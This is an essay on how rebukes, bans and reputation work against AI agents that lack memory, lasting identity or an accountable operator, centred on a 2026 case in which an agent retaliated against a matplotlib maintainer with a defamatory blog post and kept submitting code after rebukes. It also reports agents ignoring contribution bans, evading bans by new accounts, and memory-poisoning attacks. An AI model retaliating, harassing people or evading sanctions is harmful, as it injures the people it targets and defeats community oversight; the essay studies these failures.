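# Community sanctions against AI agents without lasting identity or memory

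## How rebuke, bans and reputation correct behaviour

Online communities such as open-source software projects, discussion forums and Wikipedia enforce most of their rules themselves, through community sanctions, which are penalties imposed without a court. The three that matter here are the rebuke, the ban and the loss of reputation. They developed among human members, who remember what happened to them, find it tiresome to start again under another name, and can usually be held to account. Some members are now AI agents, which here means language models that run in a loop with tools, instructions and accounts, so that they act online by themselves. An agent may have no memory of last week, no lasting name and nobody who answers for it, in which case it is unclear what a rebuke or a ban achieves. This question is already a practical one. In 2026, when matplotlib, a widely used plotting library,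 rejected an agent's code, the agent responded with a public attack.

Suppose a newcomer to a small open-source software project submits a proposed change (a pull request) without running the tests the project requires. A maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, closes the request and tells him off. He does the same thing the next week and twice more after that, so she blocks his account. She also mentions him to a friend who runs a neighbouring project, and when the newcomer turns up there, people read his code with suspicion.

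Some open-source projects put such steps in writing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies on AI-assisted contributions, most of them from popular open-source projects, and counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions. Closing pull requests made up 48.4% of these and banning or blocking users 20.8%. The Ghostty project also keeps a public denouncement list, which bars anyone on it from contributing and which other projects may consult. According to *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020), Kiesler and colleagues recommended that online communities use graduated sanctions, which start mild and get harsher, to make penalties more legitimate and more effective. They took the idea from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

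### Four effects of a sanction

The maintainer's measures can have four effects. In *correction*, the newcomer comes to see why the tests matter and runs them from then on. In *deterrence*, he still thinks they are a waste of time but runs them because he expects another penalty. In *exclusion*, the maintainer blocks him, so he cannot submit anything, whatever he thinks. In *warning*, the neighbouring project learns about him and can protect itself.

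Correction and deterrence depend on a change in the offender, whereas the community can exclude an offender and warn others even if the offender has learned nothing. There is little need to separate these effects for human members, because a single ban usually has a bit of each. With agents, a ban can have some of these effects without the others.

Even among people, the evidence for the two inner effects is mixed. The best evidence for correction comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), which studied users whose comments scored near the threshold for automatic deletion. Deletion with a warning led first-time offenders to post 4.6 fewer comments over the following week and to incur 0.12 fewer further interventions. Over three and four weeks, the drop in commenting faded, while the drop in rule-breaking largely held. This looks more like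 correction than fright, though the figures are not enough to separate the two.

Deterrence works less well. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) followed Wikipedia editors after a temporary block and found that longer blocks drove more of them away but had no apparent effect on reoffending. If fear of another block kept editors from reoffending, longer blocks should have worked better. Editors whose blocks were later shortened by a moderator reoffended much less, perhaps because they then saw the system as fair. Some of this difference may be selection, since moderators presumably show leniency to editors who already seem likely to behave. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of a debating forum on Reddit, likewise notes that research on offline punishment has found that the threat to the punished person is not enough by itself, and that perceived fairness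 is one of the things that affect the result.

For some offences, sanctions hardly correct behaviour. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) examined what Reddit users do after a removal and concluded that, for harmful or illegal content, moderation can suppress participation but cannot steer people towards compliance. Communities have long excluded their worst members without correcting them, which is tolerable as long as those members stay out.

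### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they do not change while the model is in use, even if it processes a thousand rebukes.

Everything around the model comes from the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent up, runs it and can stop it. The operator writes instructions, chooses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and often provides a memory file, which is text that the agent or the operator saves and the software loads again later. The model, instructions, tools and stored memory together form the agent's configuration, which determines how it behaves. The agent's account on a forum or code-hosting site is separate from its configuration. A community deals with the account and normally cannot see the configuration behind it.

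Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) stress in *Dissociative Identity* that an operator can change an agent's model, instructions or tools while keeping its public name. They also cite a 2025 index of agents, most of which rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two agents that appear unrelated may therefore run on identical weights and differ only in their names, instructions and tools. Banning one account leaves the same model running behind many others, some of which behave well.

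### What survives the end of a session

A session is one continuous run of an agent. During a session, the model works from its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. This text includes the instructions, the task, and what has happened so far. A rebuke that arrives during the session is added to this text and can change what the agent does next.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested something close to a rebuke. They gave four coding agents bugs to fix in projects with rules on AI contributions. When an agent broke a rule, they sent it one message that named the clause and asked it to fix the submission. The agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 unaided runs, but in all 27 runs where it received the message, it ran them afterwards. Each correction happened in the same session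 as the message, and every new run started from a fresh copy of the project, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would have lasted beyond that session.

The model itself would have kept nothing. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that each session begins with a fresh context window. OpenClaw is a program people use to run their own agents, and its *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what gets saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". But both programs carry notes across sessions. Claude Code loads notes that Claude has written from its user's corrections, and before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it reminds the agent by default to save important context. Everything that outlasts a session lies outside the model, in the instructions, the memory file, the account, the community's records and the operator's own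 memory.

A memory file can carry a rebuke into later sessions, but the agent may not load it automatically. An agent running on OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in one file, which the software loads at the start of each session, and daily notes in others. When the user starts afresh, only today's and yesterday's daily notes load automatically, and the agent has to search for older ones. Suppose the agent writes "the maintainer closed my request because I had not run the tests" in its daily notes on a Monday. By Wednesday, that line no longer loads automatically unless the agent or a background process has copied the point into the long-term file. The background process accepts only material from the owner or the agent and rejects anything marked as untrusted.

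Such a filter is justified because attackers can plant false memories in agents. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that did this with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. But a maintainer is also a stranger to the agent, and her rebuke reaches it as text from an outside website, so the filter may well block her correction too.

A rebuke saved in an agent's memory file does not guarantee that the agent will change its behaviour. Claude treats its instruction files and its own saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration", in Anthropic's words, and an operator who wants to be certain of blocking an action has to use a separate mechanism. The operator can also edit or delete the notes at any time. Some maintainers have nevertheless started telling agents to change what they have stored. Hora and colleagues report that the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running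 language models, use their contribution rules to order fully autonomous agents to stop and to "UPDATE your memory or configuration" so that they no longer target the project.

### Three gaps and what each one removes

An agent can fall short of a human member in three ways. It may have *no memory*, so nothing carries over from one session to the next. It may have *no persistent identity*, meaning no identifier that stays with it over time and can't be abandoned without loss. And it may have *no accountable operator*, either because nobody knows who runs it or because no rule makes that person bear the consequences.

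Each of these defects can occur without the others. An agent can keep a memory file for months under a pseudonym while no one in the project knows who runs it. A company can use its own verified account to run an agent that starts each day with no memory. An operator known to everyone can open a new account for the agent each week and carry the memory file across.

An assistant can have the same name throughout a product but separate memories in different parts of it. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that the memory of Claude Tag, an assistant for shared workplace channels, belongs to the channel and not to the individual user. What it learns in a private channel stays in that channel's store, so a correction made there does not reach other private channels.

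Of these gaps, a missing operator is the hardest for outsiders to detect. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes identity on today's internet as centred on accounts, with logs that connect an action to a set of credentials. It often remains unclear whether a person, an agent or some mixture of the two acted, and whether the developer, the platform, the deploying organisation or somebody who manipulated the agent should answer for it. In some cases there may be nobody to find, and Hu and colleagues point to agents started by other agents and to abandoned agents that are still running.

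The table takes the gaps one at a time and names the effect that each sanction loses when that gap is the only one.

| Sanction | No memory | No persistent identity | No accountable operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuke | Correction and deterrence of the agent end with the session | Warning: the rebuke stays with a name no longer in use | Correction from outside: nobody has to change the instructions |
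| Ban | Deterrence: the next session starts without knowledge of the ban. Exclusion holds | Exclusion: the agent returns under a new account | Deterrence: nobody has anything to lose. Exclusion holds for the one account |
| Loss of reputation | Deterrence, unless the agent looks up its own record. Warning holds | Warning and deterrence: a clean new name hides the bad record | Deterrence. Warning covers this account but not the operator's others |

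Of the things these agents lack, memory matters least to a community that only wants to protect itself. A blocked account stays blocked whether or not the agent remembers why, and neighbouring projects can read the denouncement list even if the agent on it cannot. An accountable operator can also make up for the missing memory by reading the rebuke and changing the agent's instructions, so that the agent behaves differently in its next session without remembering what it did wrong. Only the operator has learned anything, but the maintainer gets the same result as if the agent had.

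Missing identity is more serious than missing memory because it weakens exclusion and warning, the two effects that don't depend on the offender's cooperation. Human troublemakers also return under new names (whitewashing) or run several accounts at once (a Sybil attack), but this takes them some effort. For an agent, it can be as simple as respawning, which means starting the same or a similar agent under a new account after a ban. Reputation suffers most because it requires a lasting name and much else; Hu and colleagues list eight conditions.

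### Rules that work without memory

An agent can follow a rule without remembering a penalty for breaking it. If the rule is in a file that the software loads at the start of every session, it is present each time, whether the agent has broken it ten times or is new to the project. A rule loaded this way can also prevent the first offence, which would have to happen before the community could impose a sanction.

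Where a rule is placed strongly affects whether agents follow it. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested opened the file containing the relevant rule without prompting in only 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then copied the rule word for word into the instruction file that loads automatically. Where the rule required an agent to disclose that AI had done the work, compliance rose from 17% to 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance barely changed (23% before, 20% after, a difference of one run). With about 30 runs in each condition, the percentages are imprecise, but the rise for three of the four agents is too large to attribute to chance.

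The same method failed almost completely for rules that told the agent not to contribute. In projects that ban AI contributions, three of the four agents never declined the work even with the ban in their instructions, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. A direct rebuke worked little better. When told that the project did not accept AI contributions and asked to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none. A lack of memory cannot explain these failures, since the agents were given the rule in the same session. Yang and colleagues conclude that a project that wants its ban to be followed has to enforce it outside the agent, for instance with an automatic check that blocks the change or with human review.

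## The matplotlib agent that answered a rejection with an attack

Yang and colleagues rebuked their agents in copies of real projects, so no maintainer was affected. In February 2026, a similar sequence happened in public with an agent named MJ Rathbun. It broke a contribution rule, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected its contribution. The agent attacked him on its blog, he rebuked it, and it went on submitting code for days. Shambaugh is the main source for these events. He gave the first account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) and later wrote three more posts under the same title. The rest comes from the agent's blog and a statement by its anonymous operator.

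### From the pull request to the shutdown

The agent had its own account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, the site where matplotlib and many other projects keep their code. Its profile page advertised small fixes for scientific software and did not name an operator.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February. The agent opened pull request 31132, which replaced a slow array operation in matplotlib with a faster one in three files. By its own measurement, the change cut running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the issue was intended for human contributors.

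Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for any new code, someone who can show that they understand the change. The project adopted this rule because coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions and volunteers could not keep up with the reviews. The maintainers also rejected the agent's code because they had set the issue aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains that he spent more time writing up and benchmarking the issue than he would have needed to make the change himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. He considers that effort wasted on an agent that will not be around later. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge from anyone.

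The agent searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had merged a 25% speedup of his own. Shambaugh says that it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent then linked the post in the closed pull request's thread.

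A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), puts the time from submission to open conflict at two hours and lists the agent's steps under the heading "Counterattack". Shambaugh replied at length in the thread. The agent then published an apology but left the attack online. On 12 February the software developer Simon Willison (2026) covered the affair on his blog and noted that the agent still appeared to be running after the apology.

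Over the following days the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences, and nobody claimed it. Shambaugh publicly asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and he reported in his fourth post that its GitHub account was no longer active. By 21 February, roughly a week after the attack, the agent's profile announced that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and the operator was shutting the agent down by deleting the virtual machine and rented server it ran on.

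### What each sanction changed

The closure only kept the code out of matplotlib. The agent could still comment in the same thread, where it promptly posted a link to its attack. Its list of next steps included "Keep contributing to open source — this won't stop me", and it kept contributing.

Matplotlib did not ban the agent's account at the time, so nobody can say what a ban would have achieved. Shambaugh wrote in the thread that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. A ban would have kept the account out of matplotlib's discussions, but it would not have stopped the agent from posting on the blog or being active in other projects. The operator does not seem to have feared a ban, since they reckoned in their statement that the worst maintainers could do was close the pull request and block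 the account.

In the thread, Shambaugh called the blog post a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request and patiently explained that the agent should have left a comment asking for clarification. He also wrote that "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it". The apology came afterwards, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by the agent, which is consistent with the rebuke having corrected its behavior.

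It is hard to attribute the change to the rebuke, though. The operator says that the agent told them about the negative reaction and that they told it to act more professionally, so the change may have come from that message. Other people were also criticising the agent. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within a single 59-hour stretch of activity, and an apology made during a dispute is weak evidence of how the agent will behave a month later. Leaving the attack online suggests that any correction was superficial.

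Public criticism did not stop the agent from submitting code. It probably did reach the operator, who would otherwise have had little reason to make a statement. But the attention may have delayed the agent's shutdown before leading to it. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator saw the story go viral and was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it.

Public criticism in this dispute was also more effective against Shambaugh than against the agent. The agent's operator could drop the name MJ Rathbun at any time, whereas Shambaugh has only one name, the one employers search for. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked its blog directly instead of his account or the full thread. He also worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the agent's post and report that he was prejudiced.

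The same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never given. It admitted that an AI tool had made them up and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name. More than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement. Shambaugh regards this as reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication needed to win back their trust. The agent's attack also contained false material about him, but in that case nobody had to take the complaints seriously.

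GitHub lets users block an account or report it for abuse. The crabby-rathbun account could still submit code days after the attack, whether or not anyone had reported it. The only request to GitHub that Shambaugh describes was asking its staff not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. If GitHub had deleted the account early, the agent would have lost its access, at least until someone opened a new account for it, but other maintainers would have lost the easiest way to look up what it had done. Keeping the record makes more sense when an account is already inactive.

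### How a rejection became a lesson to fight back

The agent did have memory. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md, which describes in plain English how the agent should behave, and the operator published this agent's version. It included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh", followed by an instruction to read and update the agent's files, which served as its memory. The agent had permission to rewrite SOUL.md, as long as it told the user.

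Such files can preserve a rebuke, but the agent decides what the rebuke meant. Shortly after the closure, *Two Hours of War* listed four conclusions under the heading "What I Learned". The first was that some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit. The second was that research is "weaponizable", since a person's contribution history can expose hypocrisy. The third was that blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour, meaning the maintainer's, and the fourth was "Fight back".

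A later session could apply all of these lessons, but none is the one matplotlib intended. The post describes the closure as a decision based purely on the contributor's identity and omits that the issue was meant for beginners. An agent that starts fresh and reads only this summary has no memory of its own to compare it with. It would learn that the maintainer had treated it unfairly and that retaliation was the right response, so the next maintainer to close one of its requests might face a more hostile agent than Shambaugh did.

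There is no proof that this happened. The list was in a blog post, and nobody outside has shown that the agent copied it into a file that loads automatically. But the operator had told the agent to use the blog to reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub, and the agent kept the posts as files in its own repository, where it could reread them. One of the list's next steps was to watch whether Shambaugh would respond, so the list came before the apology. By the end of the week the blog therefore held two opposite accounts of the same dispute, and what the agent learned from it in a later session would have depended on which one it read.

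SOUL.md may have a similar history. The version the operator published includes instructions not to stand down when the agent is right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The operator says they do not know when "Don't stand down" or the line about championing free speech was added. They suspect that some of the text changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a platform where AI agents read each other's posts. If so, the agent had been writing a combative character for itself before it encountered Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked for the file's edit history, which could have settled this, but the operator supplied only the finished text.

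Parts of the file look human-written. Shambaugh points to "Your a scientific programming God!" and a misspelt reference to the First Amendment, though other lines read to him like AI writing. He also finds the file remarkably tame. It contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and its "only real rule" begins with "Don't be an asshole". If the file loaded as intended, the agent's context included an instruction against this kind of behaviour when it wrote the attack. But the instruction was vague, and a model that interpreted the rejection as bullying or discrimination could find more specific encouragement a few lines earlier.

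### The operator's part

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They told the agent to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests. They also told it to set up scheduled reminders to check for mentions, look for new projects and answer comments without being asked. This left few occasions when a person had to look at what it was doing.

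The operator's own messages were short, for instance "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". That habit matters more than the general lack of supervision, because criticism apparently did reach the person who could change the agent's instructions, and that person sent it back to the agent. After the attack on Shambaugh, by the operator's account, their whole response was "you should act more professional".

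The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak their personal data. They switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did. This would have made it harder for a provider to notice a pattern of misconduct. It also made the agent's name a less reliable guide to its behaviour, since the model that wrote the apology may not have been the one that wrote the attack.

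In their statement, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you". They did not explain why they had let the agent run for six more days, or accept for themselves the exposure they had let it impose on him. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he saw no good in a witch hunt.

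Much of this account has little behind it except the operator's word. The table sets out what else supports each claim.

| Operator's claim | Other support |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts | Rathbun's GitHub account is public and contains a copy of OpenClaw |
| It ran on an isolated virtual machine | Operator's word only |
| Models from several providers took turns | Operator's word only; the AI Incident Database lists the model as unknown |
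| The operator sent only brief messages | Activity by day and night fits this, but does not rule out closer direction |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | The agent wrote that guidance came only afterwards, from an account the operator controlled |
| SOUL.md read as published | A post on the agent's blog has the same text without the last several lines; the operator could edit that blog too |

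The operator says that the remark about professionalism was all they said when the agent reported the criticism. But in a GitHub comment, the agent said it was also told after the incident to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that operators pay for) on arguing. The operator may have given this advice later, or the agent may have made it up. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

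An operator can rewrite an agent's character file, take away its accounts or switch off the machine, and no boss has comparable power over an employee. The agent's comment argued the reverse, claiming that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. In this case, the operator was unwilling to use their power over the agent for six days.

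### How autonomous was the agent?

All of this assumes that the agent acted more or less by itself, which some people doubt. One reader commented under *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, that nobody can call the agent autonomous without having seen its prompt.

Shambaugh eventually estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it. He was the target of the attack, but he lays out the evidence on each side.

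His best evidence is the pattern of activity. With a reader's help, he collected the account's GitHub data and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this stretch. The agent also researched him and produced two posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts differ in style from the operator's statement, which has spelling mistakes, wanders more and uses a different kind of apostrophe.

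This makes it very likely that software wrote and published the post, but it does not show where the idea came from. An operator could have sent one sentence during those 59 hours and left the rest to the agent. Shambaugh's further arguments on this point are weaker: the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone who wanted to stir up trouble, and there was little reason to expect the post to go viral.

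On the other side, the operator is anonymous, had an obvious interest in playing down their role, and could have invented both the statement and the SOUL.md file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. If that was the operator, they had a financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely behind it. On the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, he cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people pretending to be bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook.

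Shambaugh holds that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters more for sanctions. If the operator ordered the attack, the "Fight back" list may record a person's resentment, and the case is little evidence of how agents store a rebuke. The community would then have been dealing with a person hiding behind an agent. If the agent acted alone, the rebuke went to a system that might or might not retain it, while the operator, who could have made sure it was retained, was telling the agent to handle its own correspondence.

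The evidence that could show which version is true, such as the operator's full messages and earlier drafts of SOUL.md, was most likely on the machine the operator deleted.

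## What game theory says about identities that cost nothing

The operator of MJ Rathbun is still anonymous and could start a similar agent tomorrow under another name, with no record connecting it to the attack on Shambaugh. Before AI agents, people on early auction sites and support forums could also start over under new names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation a community can sustain if any member can drop a bad name and come back as a stranger, which is known as whitewashing. They found that it can sustain quite a lot, but that newcomers are worse off as a result.

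### A game with disposable names

Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, the members of a community meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table gives a player's payoff for each combination.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
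|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

In an open-source project, cooperating might mean testing your code before you submit it, or giving a stranger's code a fair review. Friedman and Resnick admit that real interactions are rarely this simple, but the game isolates the temptation to cheat. After each period, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. A public record shows what every name has done but not who is behind it, so a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a real newcomer.

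If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who defects gains an extra 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, when the next partner retaliates. Players therefore don't gain from cheating unless they are likely to leave before then.

With free names, the rule no longer works. A cheat can take the extra payoff, change names and be welcomed as a newcomer. In theory, the community could deter all cheating by threatening that everyone will defect forever after a single defection by anyone. But then one vandal or one honest mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore add a small chance that any move goes wrong, for example because someone presses the wrong key, and study large populations, where somebody makes a mistake in almost every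 period.

Under these conditions, a convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" still works. Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, so veterans must defect just often enough to make cheating unattractive. If a tenth of the members leave each period, their formula gives about 58% of periods. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being there in the next period. If dues apply in that period, he loses 2 if he meets a veteran, and 1 if he meets another newcomer, whom he could have exploited under his old name. His expected loss is 1, the same as his gain from cheating.

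### Why nothing works much better

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium of this game yields substantially more cooperation than paying dues. Veterans must on average do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start over. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to exploit newcomers. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the community loses only 1. If newcomers instead had to start with low stakes among themselves, they would also do worse than veterans, but nobody would gain what they lost.

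Under a kinder version, players would distrust newcomers only after a period in which someone had cheated. This helps in a small group, but in a large one someone nearly always slips, so newcomers face distrust almost all the time. More elaborate schemes of this kind fail in a large community because one player's cheating barely changes the total number of defections, and so barely changes how newcomers fare in the next period.

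The result also holds when players do not calculate perfectly. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* models a population in which successful strategies spread. It finds that tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, cannot resist whitewashers unless new identities cost enough. Players who judge others by reputation can defeat whitewashers, but only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which makes the population worse off.

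Friedman and Resnick's theorem implies that cheap identities reduce the gains from cooperation, especially where turnover is high, but do not rule out trust. If a tenth of the members leave each period, a large community that charges dues still gets about 95% of the value of full cooperation. If a quarter leave, it gets about 86%. Hu and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that cheap identities break reputation, which is a stronger claim than it supports.

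### Who pays for the distrust

Nobody cheats deliberately in this equilibrium, so everyone who pays dues is an honest newcomer, except for the few players who cheated by mistake. If a tenth of the members leave each period, a newcomer loses about 1.05 on arrival. Over an average stay, he recovers about half of this by treating later arrivals the same way, but he recovers nothing if he leaves after one period.

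Friedman and Resnick give examples from the early internet. An eBay seller might send goods to an established buyer at once, but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending them. When strangers traded Magic cards, the one without a reputation had to send his first. In an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived the members for months. Afterwards, members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could check that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

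Matplotlib set easy issues aside for beginners, which is the opposite of charging newcomers dues. This is risky if an operator can create any number of apparent beginners. The project's human-in-the-loop rule offers some protection, but human beginners have to meet it too.

### Entry fees and names issued once

One of Friedman and Resnick's remedies is an entry fee for every new name. A fee makes starting over expensive without requiring veterans to mistreat anyone, and it wastes nothing because the money only changes hands. The community could distribute the fees among its members, but some members would then stay only to collect their share, and people who expected a short stay would not get their money back.

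Fees that the community keeps cause a problem because people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players to whom a given sum matters a hundred times as much as it does to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out altogether. The same would happen in a project that charged students and companies equally for each account. Members would forfeit a stake only for misconduct, but someone would have to decide what counts as misconduct. For Friedman and Resnick, the advantage of a plain fee is that it needs no such authority.

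"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors identifiers that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, certifies one pseudonym for a given "arena", such as a group of related forums, and refuses any second request. Members can still use uncertified pseudonyms, but everyone distrusts those, so honest newcomers choose certified ones and others can trust them immediately. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes.

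The intermediary doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the procedure to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary's signature goes through to the letter inside, which names the pseudonym, but the intermediary never reads the letter. A broad arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart, such as a support group and a shop. Someone could get several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

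### How long does distrust have to last?

An invented example shows how these costs compare. Suppose that cheating once brings a gain of 10, a new name is free, and each period as a distrusted newcomer costs 2, starting in the period after the cheating. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that a loss one period away counts for 90% of a loss now, a loss two periods away for 81%, and so on. After *n* periods of distrust, the total penalty is

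2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 18 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

A cheat would lose 9.4 over seven periods of probation, less than the 10 he gained by cheating, so seven periods do not deter him. Eight periods do, because he would lose 10.3. An honest newcomer faces the same eight periods but loses more, 11.4, because his start at once, and he has not gained 10 first. Even permanent distrust would make a cheat lose only 18, so no probation, however long, deters someone who can gain 20.

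Now suppose the cheat opens a second account in advance and leaves it idle while its probation runs. If he is caught, he moves to that account and serves only the rest of its probation.

| Periods the spare account has already served | Penalty left for cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0 |

A spare account only one period old reduces the penalty to 9.4, which is too small to deter cheating. If a cheater opens one account every period, from the ninth period on he has a new trusted account each period and can cheat every time. Extending the probation only makes him start opening accounts earlier, and it makes every honest newcomer wait longer.

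This works because the cheat gives up nothing while the spare account ages. If newcomers have to give something up, for instance by doing reviews for others, then the cheat has to do so for each spare account as well. He would give up 11.4 to prepare one, for a gain of 10 that arrives seven periods later and is worth only 4.8 when he begins, so cheating would no longer be worth the preparation. A waiting period is therefore a much weaker deterrent than an equal amount of real work, provided that the work is as much of a burden for the cheat as for everyone else.

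### Many names at once

Someone who switches to a spare account to escape a penalty is still whitewashing, because they abandon one name for another. In a Sybil attack, one person uses several names at the same time and passes them off as different people. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard this is to rule out in peer-to-peer networks. These networks store copies of a file on several computers in case one is faulty or dishonest, but this doesn't help if all the copies go to one computer under several names. An online community that counts votes, ratings or approvals has the same problem.

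Without a trusted authority, a member can check newcomers herself or rely on others who have checked them. If she checks them herself, the only direct proof that two accounts belong to different parties is that they complete a task one party could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computing power, such as a puzzle that takes a computer a certain time to solve. But someone with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members. The member running the tests must also test every account at the same time. Otherwise, a single computer could solve the puzzles one after another under any number of names.

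Relying on other members to vouch for newcomers creates further problems. Suppose a community admits anyone for whom five members vouch. An attacker who gets five accounts accepted can then use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one account can get more accepted if members run their tests at different times. With a hundred honest members, he can present a different name to each group of five in turn and end up with twenty accepted accounts.

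Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. Everyone would need nearly equal resources, and all members would have to test all newcomers simultaneously. Some networks rely on such an authority indirectly, for example by identifying a computer by its internet address, which outside organisations allocate.

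Naming an authority does not solve the problem by itself. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check this by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Ratings that depend on who is asking

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that fake accounts can distort the reputations calculated by a large class of methods. They treat a community as a network of trust between members, and a reputation function turns this network into scores. The function is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on the members' names. It is *non-trivial* if it can give some members higher scores than others. No symmetric, non-trivial reputation function is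 safe from Sybil attacks, which use fake accounts to manipulate scores.

Suppose Ana has the best reputation in a forum and Ben has a mediocre one. Ben creates a fake account for every member, including Ana and himself, and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real members do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function has to give the fake Ana the same score as the real one, so Ben controls an account that ties for first place.

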